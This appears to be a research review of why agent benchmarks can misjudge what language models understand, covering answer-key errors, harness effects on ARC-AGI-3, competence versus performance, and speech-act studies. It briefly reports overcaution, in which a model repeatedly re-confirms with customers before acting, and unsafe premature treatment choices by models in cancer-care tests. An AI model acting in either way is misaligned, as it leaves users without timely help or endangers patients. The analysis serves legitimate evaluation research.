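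When the six systems got at least one fact wrong, they still chose the right action in 62 to 70 percent of states. The choice may not have depended on the misread fact, or several actions may have been correct. In one set of cooking games with altered rules, a smaller model called Kev-9B acted correctly in 83 percent of states but never answered all the questions about the rules correctly. A more extreme case comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose successor supplied some of Li and colleagues' states. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, because leaving the database untouched can count as success when a task requires no change to it.

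Some answers were scored as misreadings because the answer key was wrong. In 303 household states, two pieces of furniture shared one location in the simulator, and the key named a different piece from the one in the text. The four strong systems that Li and colleagues checked gave the answer in the text 98 to 99 percent of the time and were marked wrong.

Two comparisons between JEV and Gemma show why a tester needs to measure both actions and answers. On 300 coding states, both models chose the right next action every time, but JEV answered 85.2 percent of the probes correctly and Gemma 97.1 percent. On 600 newly generated cooking-game states, both answered every probe correctly, but JEV chose the right action in 95.0 percent of states and Gemma in 73.2 percent. A tester who used only one measure would have missed either Gemma's advantage on the coding probes or JEV's advantage in choosing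 cooking-game actions.

Li and colleagues changed one field in the customer-service records so that the policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every probe about the edited records correctly, but they changed their action in only 22 to 57 percent of 83 matched cases.

### States in which the facts are enough

To rule out a missing fact as the explanation, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 states whose probes cover every fact needed to determine the correct action. Each state has an ordered list of four rules and a default action, and the model must apply the first rule whose condition holds. In a refund policy, for instance, the first rule might be to replace a damaged parcel, and the second to refund an order still within the return period. If both conditions hold, the agent should send a replacement. The record also establishes four facts that no rule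 mentions but that suggest plausible actions, and later events can overturn earlier ones.

JEV scored 1.000 when it received only the rules and the current facts, so it could apply the rules perfectly. It also answered 97 to 100 percent of the probes correctly from the full record, as did the other main systems in this experiment. But its score fell to 0.791 when it had to both work out the current facts from the full record and choose an action.

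The model's 251 errors suggest how this happened. It never applied a rule whose condition was false. In 125 cases it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied, in 103 it acted on a true fact that was irrelevant to the rules, and in 23 it fell back on the default. Rewording the record made almost no difference. Removing the irrelevant facts and moving the decisive evidence to the end each helped by about 8 points. Only a summary of the relevant facts in one place closed nearly the whole gap.

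Li and colleagues also used JEV's own answers to the probes as the summary, which raised its score to 0.968. A simple program that applied the rules to those answers scored 0.996. This is strong evidence that JEV's errors on these states came from failing to combine facts it could already report. Adding the same number of irrelevant facts lowered JEV's score to 0.751, so the improvement did not come from having more text.

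Other systems failed differently or not at all. Clef's main problem was that irrelevant facts influenced its choices, and removing them raised its score by 33 points. Gemma scored 0.991 from the full record, so models that choose without reasoning do not necessarily have the weakness.

GPT-6.1 scored 1.000 from the facts alone and 0.928 from the full record, but its errors had a different cause. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, and in 62 it applied a rule whose condition was false. Its own answers raised the score only to 0.931 because they repeated its misreadings. So when the probes determined the action, most of GPT-6.1's errors followed a misreading, whereas on the ordinary states most did not. This is a reason to doubt that the 85 percent in the first table measures only bad decisions.

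### Why extra facts help less on ordinary states

Giving a model its own answers helped far less on ordinary states. On a sample of 2,783 such states, even giving the models the correct answers to the probes raised JEV's accuracy by only 4.0 points and GPT-6.1's by 1.3. Reminders like those in SimpleToM are therefore not a general fix, at least when the questions leave out something the decision needs.

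Li and colleagues looked for what JEV was missing in 644 household states, and it was mostly a plan. They wrote much fuller probes, covering where the agent had last seen each object it still needed, which places it had not yet searched, and whether it had already cleaned or heated the object it was holding. Adding all these facts raised JEV's accuracy by 5.3 points, from 71.6 percent. Stating the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to the sink, raised it by 16.3 points, and the facts and sub-goal together brought it to 92.9 percent.

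But a plan did not always help. In 37 percent of the errors JEV made without assistance, it named the right sub-goal and all the right facts when asked separately. Extra facts could also mislead. When Gemma had already seen one object it needed but not another, giving it a list of unsearched places led it to search instead of fetching the first object, and its accuracy on those states fell from 65.9 to 34.1 percent.

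GPT-6.1's results raise doubts about probing for a plan at all. It chose the right action in 95.3 percent of these states but named the right sub-goal in only 35.2 percent. Li and colleagues infer that the model doesn't use the sub-goals, as their benchmark labels them, to make its decisions. Similarly, a person who drives to work without thinking of the trip as a series of turns might do badly when asked to name the next turn. A wrong answer to a probe may therefore show only that the tester divides up the task differently from the model.

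### Correct actions that the key leaves out

Some actions scored as wrong were just as good as those in the answer key, which the analysis so far has assumed is correct. Li and colleagues replayed every action scored as wrong in the three simulators and counted how many steps it added to the shortest way of finishing the task. Between 5 and 42 percent of a system's "wrong" actions added none, depending on the system and the simulator.

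An overly strict answer key affects the strongest model, GPT-6.1, most, because it makes few real mistakes. When GPT-6.1 read the situation correctly but chose an action the key marked wrong, that action was optimal in 34 percent of cases in the household, 64 percent in the grid world and 96 percent in the cooking game. So in the cooking game, almost all of its apparent failures to act on a correct reading came from the key. A few of these actions may have been lucky, because the replay scores an action by its outcome, while the key is based on what the agent had seen.

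A key that omits correct actions makes the knowing-doing gap look larger, while a key with wrong facts makes it look smaller, because a model that read the text correctly is counted as having misread it. When Li and colleagues removed the household states with faulty facts, the share of household errors that followed a correct reading rose from 66 to 71 percent for JEV and from 81 to 89 percent for Gemma.

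In customer service, it is unclear whether caution should count as a mistake. GPT-6.1 had the lowest accuracy of the six systems there, at 70.9 percent. In 16.7 percent of the states where the correct action in the key was something like changing a booking, the model wrote to the customer instead, usually after the customer had confirmed the change. In another 5.3 percent, it looked something up again first. These two habits account for 80 percent of its customer service errors. The key came from successful runs, so it records one way to succeed and does not show that a more cautious way would have failed. Asking for a second confirmation may annoy the customer, but it is a different kind of fault from not knowing what the customer wants. GPT-6.1 was also more accurate than four of the other systems when the right step was to reply.

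Keys that list only one action are especially prone to this problem. Suppose two agents each choose the listed action 60 percent of the time. When they don't, the first picks an equally good alternative and the second makes a mistake. Both score 60 percent, although the first is never wrong. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses a similar example to explain why such scores can be poor predictors of success in live use. *OpenCUA* (2025) had people list several valid actions for each step of its own computer-use test.

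Checks on finished tasks have the same weakness. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 10.7 percent of them, the agent had completed the task but the checking program rejected the result, and in another 4.7 percent the task itself was broken. The rate ranged from none of 24 runs on one benchmark to 5 of 23 on another. The review covered only runs scored as failures, so it doesn't show how often a benchmark passes an agent that should have failed.

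*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026), an audit of nine benchmarks that require models to apply written rules, reports both kinds of mistake. On one tax form, the taxpayer must enter zero if a certain line is negative, but the program that produced the answer key left the line at −$1,090. A model that followed the instruction and found that the taxpayer owed $703 was marked wrong because the key listed a $387 refund. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 answers. A tester comparing answers with actions would have concluded that the model knew the rule but failed to apply it. On another benchmark, Xiao and Cai submitted replies that reversed the required budget decisions but received full credit because they contained the right totals.

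### How far the results apply to models that reason

Li and colleagues' evidence about reasoning models is thin because only one of the 18 systems, GPT-6.1, reasoned before answering. It shared the fast systems' overall pattern, but strict keys account for part of its gap, and feeding it its own answers did not help. The exact percentages and the remedy that worked for JEV therefore may not carry over to reasoning models. The figures for the 17 fast systems may also date quickly. One of them, the Decisions API, was still in public beta when Li and colleagues tested it, and OpenAI released an updated version on October 22.

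The finding that a model can report the facts and still act badly carries over. Using beliefs estimated from the model's internal activations, Okcu and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the gap between beliefs and actions in gpt-oss-20b but did not remove it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, 2026) used similar estimates and found a weak link between beliefs and actions in three families of open models.

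The effect of reasoning also depends on the task. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, sorted 18 models' behaviour into a similar set of four outcomes. They asked each model which tools a task required, such as a search engine or a weather service, and separately observed which tools it used. On tasks that needed tools throughout, Qwen3-235B identified the right tools but acted wrongly 43.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for its reasoning version. On tasks that needed tools for only some steps, models without reasoning usually got both the judgement and the action wrong. GPT-5.5, which reasons, did this much less often, but in 57.3 percent of cases it judged correctly and then acted wrongly. On these tasks, reasoning seems to have improved the model's judgement more than its actions.

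In tasks that needed no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that none was needed but used one anyway in 23.1 percent of cases without reasoning and 42.0 percent with it. Whether this counts as a wrong action depends on the answer key. With reasoning, Claude completed 96.2 percent of these tasks successfully, so the extra tool calls added time and expense but rarely spoiled the result.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a longer task, in which a model manages an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week the model reads reports on topics such as demand, ports and suppliers, writes down what it thinks is happening, and places an order. Four models named between 84 and 88 percent of the hidden problems, usually in the week they began, but their scores were far apart. A score of 0 matches the cost of a simple rule that ignores all warning signs, and a score of 1 matches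 the cost of a program that tracks the probability of each problem. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.23. The two models that scored below 0 had noticed problems slightly sooner than the other two.

The program learns about current problems from the same reports as the models, which makes it a fairer standard than most. However, it knows the exact chances of a problem starting or ending, while the models have only a general description. This matters because naming a problem does not meet Li and colleagues' condition. A model that writes "the port is congested" may be right in two different weeks, yet the best order may be large in one week and zero in the other, depending on the stock in hand and how long the congestion is likely to last. Clearly, noticing problems can't explain the differences in cost between the four models,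 but judging how serious the problems were might explain part of them.

The weekly figures also need careful interpretation. Claude ran out of stock in 34 percent of the weeks when it had correctly named a problem, but in only 19 percent of the weeks when it had missed one. Recognizing a problem is unlikely to cause a stockout. Deb and Krishnan point out that the worst problems are both the easiest to notice and the hardest to deal with, so even perfect decisions would leave some shelves empty after a correct diagnosis.

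## Competence, performance and the limits of a wrong action as evidence

Someone who saw only the empty shelves of Deb and Krishnan's importer would learn little about what the model had understood. Linguists have long had a similar worry about speech. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of the language, from her performance, which is what she says on a particular occasion, when she may be tired or lose track of a long sentence. More generally, competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does under particular test conditions. A wrong action is part of a model's performance, and it shows missing understanding only if the test conditions didn't cause it.

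### What an action demands besides understanding

Suppose Tom understands perfectly well that people act on what they believe, and wants to help Anne. He can still fail her in at least five ways:

- Finding the facts: he never looked into the kitchen, so he doesn't know the backpack is there.
- Planning: he decides to tell her after lunch, when she will already have left for the office.
- Using the interface: he writes the message in a form the simulator rejects.
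- Holding a long history: he saw the backpack sixty steps ago, and the record he receives now covers only the last forty.
- Willingness to commit: he is fairly sure the backpack is hers, but keeps checking instead of telling her.

Small risks of this kind add up. If Tom meets each demand 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, he meets all five only 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of the time, and fails in the other 41 percent without misunderstanding anyone. A model that understands nothing and picks one of four actions at random is wrong 75 percent of the time, so it is only 0.75/0.41 = 1.8 times as likely as Tom to choose a wrong action. A tester who initially thought the two equally likely should be about 65 percent confident, after seeing a wrong action, that understanding is missing. If the test involved only one of the five demands, the ratio would be 0.75/0.10 = 7.5, and the tester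 could be 88 percent confident. These numbers are invented, but in general a wrong action is strong evidence of missing understanding only where a system that understood would rarely have chosen it.

Recent models do fail on these demands separately. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested them on interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, and sorted the failures by cause. Misreading the screenshot accounted for 57.1 percent, and every model's main problem was judging depth in a flat picture of a 3D scene. Errors in using the interface accounted for only 7.4 percent. In all 28 of these, the model missed a key frame because it had sent several actions at once or acted too early, and none was a misplaced click.

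Some of the puzzles require the test-taker to rotate, fold or cut an object mentally, but a low score on them doesn't necessarily show poor spatial reasoning. In 35 of the 63 failures on these puzzles, the model misread the scene before it reached that step. Those 35 failures are not evidence either way about whether it could have manipulated the object correctly.

A model can also fail at planning alone. The fast model JEV improved far more when Li and colleagues told it the next sub-goal than when they gave it extra facts.

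### Children who look in the right place

Developmental psychologists have argued about these demands for decades, starting from the opposite observation. Three-year-olds usually fail the false-belief task by naming the place where the object really is. In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told children a false-belief story about a mouse and his cheese. Before asking the question, they wondered aloud where the mouse would look for the cheese. Most children aged about 2 years and 11 months or older looked towards the place where the mouse believed the cheese was, but many of them then gave the wrong answer.

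Later studies measured subjects' gaze instead of asking them a question. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-old infants looked longer when an adult reached for a toy somewhere other than where she believed it was. They took this as a sign that the infants had expected otherwise. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person searches for somebody in an ape costume who slipped away while the person was out of sight. The apes tended to look first at the hiding place where the person had last seen the costumed figure. A test that relied on answers would have shown nothing about the apes' expectations, because apes can't answer a question about Sally.

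The usual explanation is that answering the question demands more than looking does. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, list some of the extra demands on a child: understanding what the adult is asking, remembering several pieces of information, and holding back a tempting response. They informally define a task demand as a challenge unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but presenting the same sums as word problems changes its task demands.

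However, the looking results have not replicated well. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four influential tests of anticipatory looking with the original materials. They reliably reproduced only one, and it also failed once they removed its confounds. They found no correlations between the tests either, although a child's results on one should predict results on another if both measure an understanding of belief. In 2021 Dora Kampis and colleagues, working in two laboratories, failed to replicate a well-known study of two-year-olds whose method the ape researchers had adapted. These doubts led many laboratories to collaborate on a project called ManyBabies 2. It starts with a simpler question than false belief, which is whether toddlers show by where they look that they distinguish someone who knows where an object is from someone who doesn't.

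Even a reliable pattern of looking can have more than one explanation. Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested in 2005 that infants might follow the rule that people search where they last saw a thing, without any idea of belief. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues partly answered this with an experiment on apes. They gave some apes experience with a screen that blocked their view, and others experience with a similar-looking one that they could see through from close up. All the apes then watched the same film of a person behind such a screen. Only those that had found the screen opaque tended to expect the person to search in the wrong place. A rule about what is visible in the film can't explain this difference, because all the apes saw the same film.

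In this research, toddlers' behaviour seemed to reveal an ability that their answers hid. In SimpleToM and many other studies of language models, answers reveal an ability that does not show up in choices. The two patterns are compatible if the measure with the heavier extra demands is the one that hides the ability. Toddlers find looking easier than answering a question. A chat model has had extensive training in answering questions, so the long household task is harder for it. Relying only on answers would therefore underrate the toddlers, if the looking results are sound, and relying only on actions would underrate the models.

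Removing demands from a task makes a failure more informative, but the failed replications suggest that it can also let a subject succeed without the ability being tested, for example by using a rule about where people search. A tester who used only looking times would have credited infants with too much ability.

### Language models that know more than they report

A language model's answers can understate what it knows. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what a model knows about language. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and a researcher with access to the probabilities can check whether it does. The other test is to show the model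 the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. This question requires a metalinguistic judgement, meaning a judgement about language, while the probabilities measure how the model uses what it knows.

Hu and Levy tested six models, the largest from the GPT-3.5 family, on predicting words, judging which of two words was more plausible, and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. With few exceptions, the models scored better when measured directly, by the probabilities they assigned to text, than when asked a question. The further a question was from plain word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct ones. A model that fails when asked about a rule of grammar may therefore still have learned the rule, and Hu and Levy warn against treating such failures as conclusive.

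Hu and Levy also propose a way to distinguish competence from performance in models: competence is the information in the model's probabilities for strings of words, and performance is what it does when prompted. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued in the same year that models don't need this distinction. A person can recover from a slip of grammar with more time, but a given model computes the same probabilities from the same text however long it has, so in his view its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that models often correct their errors when the prompt contains examples or they can reason in writing first. This reply seems right, since neither change alters what the model learned in training. But their distinction is hard to apply to actions. The probability of "tell Anne" after a story about a backpack is already a choice under one set of conditions, and there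 is no reason to treat it as a purer measure of competence than the choice under another.

Hu and Frank followed this up by asking whether the extra demands hurt weak models most, as they seem to hurt younger children. They tested 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of their comparisons was again between questions and direct probabilities, and the other was between producing an answer and favouring the right one of several options. If *a* is a model's accuracy with the less demanding method and *b* its accuracy with the more demanding one, the demand gap is

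ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)).

Scores of 90 and 80 percent give a gap of 0.81, while scores of 60 and 50 percent give a gap of 0.41. The formula weights a ten-point difference more heavily near the top of the scale, so a gap that shrinks in large models isn't just the result of high scores having no room to differ.

The gap shrank significantly with model size on digit puzzles, grammar and word prediction. The effect was not statistically significant for trick questions such as "A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost?" (The answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first.) Hu and Frank also tested one model at different points in its training. The less demanding methods detected its abilities earlier, so the point at which a model "acquires" an ability depends partly on the test.

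None of these models could do household tasks or use a web browser, and today's models are far more capable. The gap between a model's answer to a question and the probabilities it assigns probably matters less now, although the companies that sell the leading models no longer make this easy to check. But tests are also more demanding, and an agent that has to explore, remember and plan over hundreds of steps faces more obstacles unrelated to the ability under test than a small model did when asked about the keys to the cabinet.

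Looking inside the model to get around this problem has its own difficulties. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short medical cases to a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The model flagged 65 of the 144 dangerous cases in its replies, or 45 percent. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. Given one dangerous and one harmless case, the classifier ranked the dangerous one higher 98.2 percent of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it fails to express, and put the gap at 53 points.

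The subtraction compares two different quantities, since the 45 percent depends on how readily the model raises an alarm and the 98.2 percent does not. The 98.2 percent may also partly reflect who wrote each case instead of what the model knows about danger. One physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 dangerous ones. The other half are 200 real patient messages, of which 188 are harmless. A classifier that only recognised the physician's writing would therefore rank a dangerous case above a harmless one about 83 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Information can also be present in a model without being in a form the model can use. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction associated with correct alarms, the most successful setting fixed 19 of the 79 missed dangers and lost 4 of the 65 that the model had caught.

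### Which score measures the model?

The effect of test conditions is clearest in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to learn by acting what the objects do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels that build on one another. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a model can't rely on what it has read.

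The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline, and reasoning between actions does not count. This rightly penalises blind trial and error, since a program can solve many levels without learning anything. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one that only keeps a systematic map of which actions it has tried where. On six preview games, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, much better than the language-model agents of the time.

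The foundation reports that people can solve all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1 percent in March 2026. According to *VISTA* (2026), ten newcomers tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. So some people can solve each game, but many individuals would fail some of the games.

In July OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, and traced part of the problem to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the investigation, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh on each turn from a list of its past moves and some short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest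 part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model condense old material instead of losing it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | official | 13.3% |
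| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | reasoning kept, old material condensed | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | Schema | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | adapted to OpenAI's models | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | semi-private | standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | semi-private | adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |

The foundation itself ran GPT-6 Astra on both the standard and adapted harnesses in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The extra memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning effort did. On the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. On the adapted one, it was above 98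 percent at both settings. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the successor model reached 100 percent on the adapted harness in November.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role in the 99.9 percent score. According to ARC Prize, the adapted harness supplies no rules, goals or hints, and returns to the model what the model had already worked out. If Astra plays nearly perfectly when it can remember its own conclusions, then it loses the 37 points on the standard harness mostly because it forgets, and the lower score is poor evidence that it can't understand an unfamiliar game. The under-1-percent scores of March may have understated what those models could do in the same way, though nobody can say by how much.

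The Schema result in the table is different because the harness contributes a method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and plan inside it. The model's weights stay the same, but knowing to use that method is arguably part of what the games are meant to test. The 95.4 percent also includes reruns. When Sol scored below 80 percent on a game, the researchers ran it again at a higher effort and kept the better result.

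So the choice between scores depends on the question. The adapted score is the better guide to what Astra is able to do, because it removes a handicap without supplying any of the reasoning. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies' models under one set of rules, though models that happen to write good notes still have an advantage. Someone deploying an agent needs the score from the harness they will use.

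### Accuracy and readiness to commit

A model's willingness to commit is harder to separate from its understanding, because waiting is sometimes the right decision. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 2,005 decisions to make about cancer patients. Of these, 1,586 came from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a group of American cancer centres, and the rest came from published cases of colorectal cancer. The models could go ahead with a treatment, send the patient down another pathway, or stop and ask for more information.

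Two of the nine models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, acted much more readily than the others. They went ahead or rerouted the patient in 27 and 33 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent for the rest. They also made unsafe commitments, such as choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible, on about 21 percent of the guideline items, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the rest. They gained no accuracy overall. GPT-5.5 got 30.2 percent of the guideline items right and Gemini 3.1 got 15.8 percent, while the most accurate model, the cautious Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 37.2 percent.

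This result depends on the mix of items. By the paper's count, about 84 percent of the guideline items call for more information before anyone acts, so models lose points for acting too soon far more often than for holding back too long. On the two kinds of item where the right decision is to move the patient to another pathway, GPT-5.5 had the best scores of all nine models, though they were only 14 and 19 percent. Gemini 3.1 did worse overall than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but improved on both of these, from 1.5 to 7.4 percent and from 0.9 to 10 percent. Greater readiness to act can therefore raise one score and lower another without any change in what a model knows about cancer. GPT-6.1's habit of asking customers for a second confirmation shows the opposite extreme, a reluctance to act.

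Zhang and colleagues also report that in 3 to 9 percent of items, a model mentioned the right next step in its reasoning but did not choose it. They call these failures of decision rather than of knowledge. The cautious models had the largest shares, which is consistent with that interpretation. But the scoring program only checks whether the step appears in the text. A model that lists three possible treatments but can't identify the right one will usually have mentioned it, and may well lack the knowledge to choose. The 3 to 9 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often a model had the necessary knowledge and failed only to commit to the right step.

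### Better questions instead of more actions

If actions bring in so many extra demands, a tester might do better to keep using questions but test more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, does this with 544 prompts that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Each prompt targets a single ability so that testers can trace a failure to its cause. None involves tools or a harness, so the result reflects the model. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to be right consistently across variants and repeated attempts.

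The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent under the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. So the model with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's adapted harness still makes mistakes on some families of very easy questions.

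Part of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get all four right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). If the errors cluster on the same prompts, the score falls by less. An average of 86 percent is close to what scattered errors would produce, so it doesn't necessarily indicate a special weakness. The researchers also kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so failures are more common than they would be in a random sample of easy questions.

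The comparison still helps separate ability from reliability. In every family, each of the five best models answered correctly at least once in four tries. So when one of them miscounts the mugs, it is usually wrong to infer that it can't count mugs, but a tester who ran each item once couldn't tell. Most action-based tests are long and expensive, and testers often run each task only once, as Juneja and colleagues did with their harder household tasks. A single wrong action there might be a lapse that the same model would avoid on the next attempt.

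However, stricter questions can't replace actions. A prompt about mugs directs the model's attention to the mugs. It removes the demands of memory and interface, but also the need to notice what matters without being prompted, which is the ability Zhou and colleagues and Gu and colleagues set out to test. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam* concerned visual perception, and a model could correct all of them and still let Anne walk to the office. To find out whether it would, a tester has to put the model in Tom's place more than once, include a version in which Anne already knows where her backpack is, and provide a record long enough to show that Tom saw the backpack.

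## When different interpretations lead to the same action

Suppose Tom tells Anne that her backpack is in the kitchen. He may have noticed that she was heading for the wrong room, or he may tell everybody where their things are. Even in a test that makes few demands on memory or planning, a right action may not show how someone interpreted the situation, because different interpretations can lead to the same action and one interpretation can lead to several actions.

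Lombardi and Lenci point out that one interpretation permits many actions. A listener who takes "Can you open the window?" as a request, but knows the handle is broken, can say so, fetch pliers, phone the landlord or switch on a fan. An answer key that lists only the first of these would unfairly penalize a model that understood the request and chose the fan. The same action can also fit several interpretations. "The handle's broken" is a sensible reply both to a request and to someone who only wants to know whether the window opens. The tester learns from this reply that the listener knows about the handle, but learns almost nothing about how he interpreted the question.

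Adding actions to the answer key eases the first problem. Li and colleagues' replays are one way to find actions to add, since they revealed optimal actions that had been scored as errors. But each addition also makes it easier for a model that misunderstood to be scored as correct.

### Which window tasks separate the two readings?

Lombardi and Lenci give an expected action for each of their five window tasks, but they do not check which tasks can show whether a listener heard a request or a literal question. This report adds that check in the table, using the knowledge and expected actions they describe.

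| Task: who knows about the handle | A listener who hears a request | A listener who hears a literal question | The expected action fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only the listener | says the window won't open | says the window won't open | both readings |
| 2: only the speaker | tries to open it | says "yes", or tries it to make sure | mainly the request |
| 3: both | says the window won't open | says the window won't open | both readings |
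| 4: as Task 1, and the listener knows what the speaker believes | says the window won't open | says the window won't open | both readings |
| 5: as Task 3, and the listener knows what the speaker believes | says the window won't open | says whether it will open despite the handle | only the literal question |

In Tasks 1, 3 and 4, a correct choice can't show which interpretation the listener had. Task 2 only partly distinguishes the interpretations. Its four options come from the different versions of the scene. A simple "yes" isn't the right response in any version, so it isn't an option, and a listener who takes the question literally may choose to try the window because that is closest to an answer.

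Task 5 best separates the literal reading from the request, but mostly when the listener chooses the expected action, which fits only the literal reading. A listener who understands that the speaker is asking whether the window will open despite the handle, and who thinks it won't, may well say so. A listener who hears a request would say the same thing, so this response, which counts as an error, doesn't show which reading the listener had in mind.

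A listener who always interpreted the remark as a request could therefore be right in Tasks 1 to 4. One who always interpreted it as a literal question could be right in Tasks 1, 3, 4 and 5, provided they noticed in Task 5 that the speaker already knew about the handle. Both would score four out of five on the window example. The study's threats, refusals and ironic remarks would each need a separate check. This overlap between interpretations does not explain GPT-4o-mini's low scores, because it did poorly even on the tasks that either interpretation would pass. The overlap matters more for a stronger model, whose high score might look like evidence that it had interpreted the remark correctly.

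### How much an action tells

An action favours one interpretation over another by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. For the window,

odds of a request after the action = odds before × P(action | request) / P(action | literal question).

In an invented example, a listener with a working window opens it with probability 0.9 if he hears a request and 0.3 if he hears a literal question. If the tester began with even odds, seeing him open the window makes the odds 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1, and the probability that he heard a request rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If he leaves the window shut, the odds become 0.1/0.7, or 1 to 7, and the probability falls to about 0.13. In this case the tester learns more when he leaves the window shut than when he opens it. If instead the handle is broken and he reports this with probability 0.95 under either reading, the odds stay even and the probability stays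 at 0.5, so the tester learns nothing from the report about how he took the remark.

Small children may be a real case of a ratio near 1. *Children's comprehension of their mothers' question-directives* (1978) describes five children, aged 19 to 28 months, playing with their mothers. All of them responded with action when their mothers asked for it, however subtly the mothers phrased the request. Adults are thought to need sophisticated rules to do this, but the paper proposes that two-year-olds just have a simple habit of responding with action. Shatz (1978), in *On the development of communicative understandings*, tested such a habit in two experiments and argues that it happens to suit many of the messages people address to young children. If a child acts on whatever she hears, then closing the door after hearing a question about it is no evidence that she understood the question as a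 request.

The ratio also depends on what else the listener wants. Someone who is too lazy to get up will leave the window shut under either reading. To estimate the two probabilities, a tester has to assume something about the listener's motives or observe what many listeners do.

### What shopkeepers say when asked about closing time

Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, took the second approach. A caller telephoned 950 merchants in the San Francisco area and asked each one question. In the first of five experiments, she wanted to know when the shop closed and varied the wording of her question, with 30 merchants hearing each version. The table gives the percentage of merchants who answered only the literal question ("No"), answered it and added the closing time ("No, we close at nine"), or gave only the time.

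| Wording | Literal answer only | Literal answer and time | Time only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could you tell me what time you close tonight? | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight? | 0 | 23 | 70 |
| Do you close before seven tonight? | 13 | 57 | 27 |
| I was wondering whether you close before seven tonight? | 3 | 60 | 37 |

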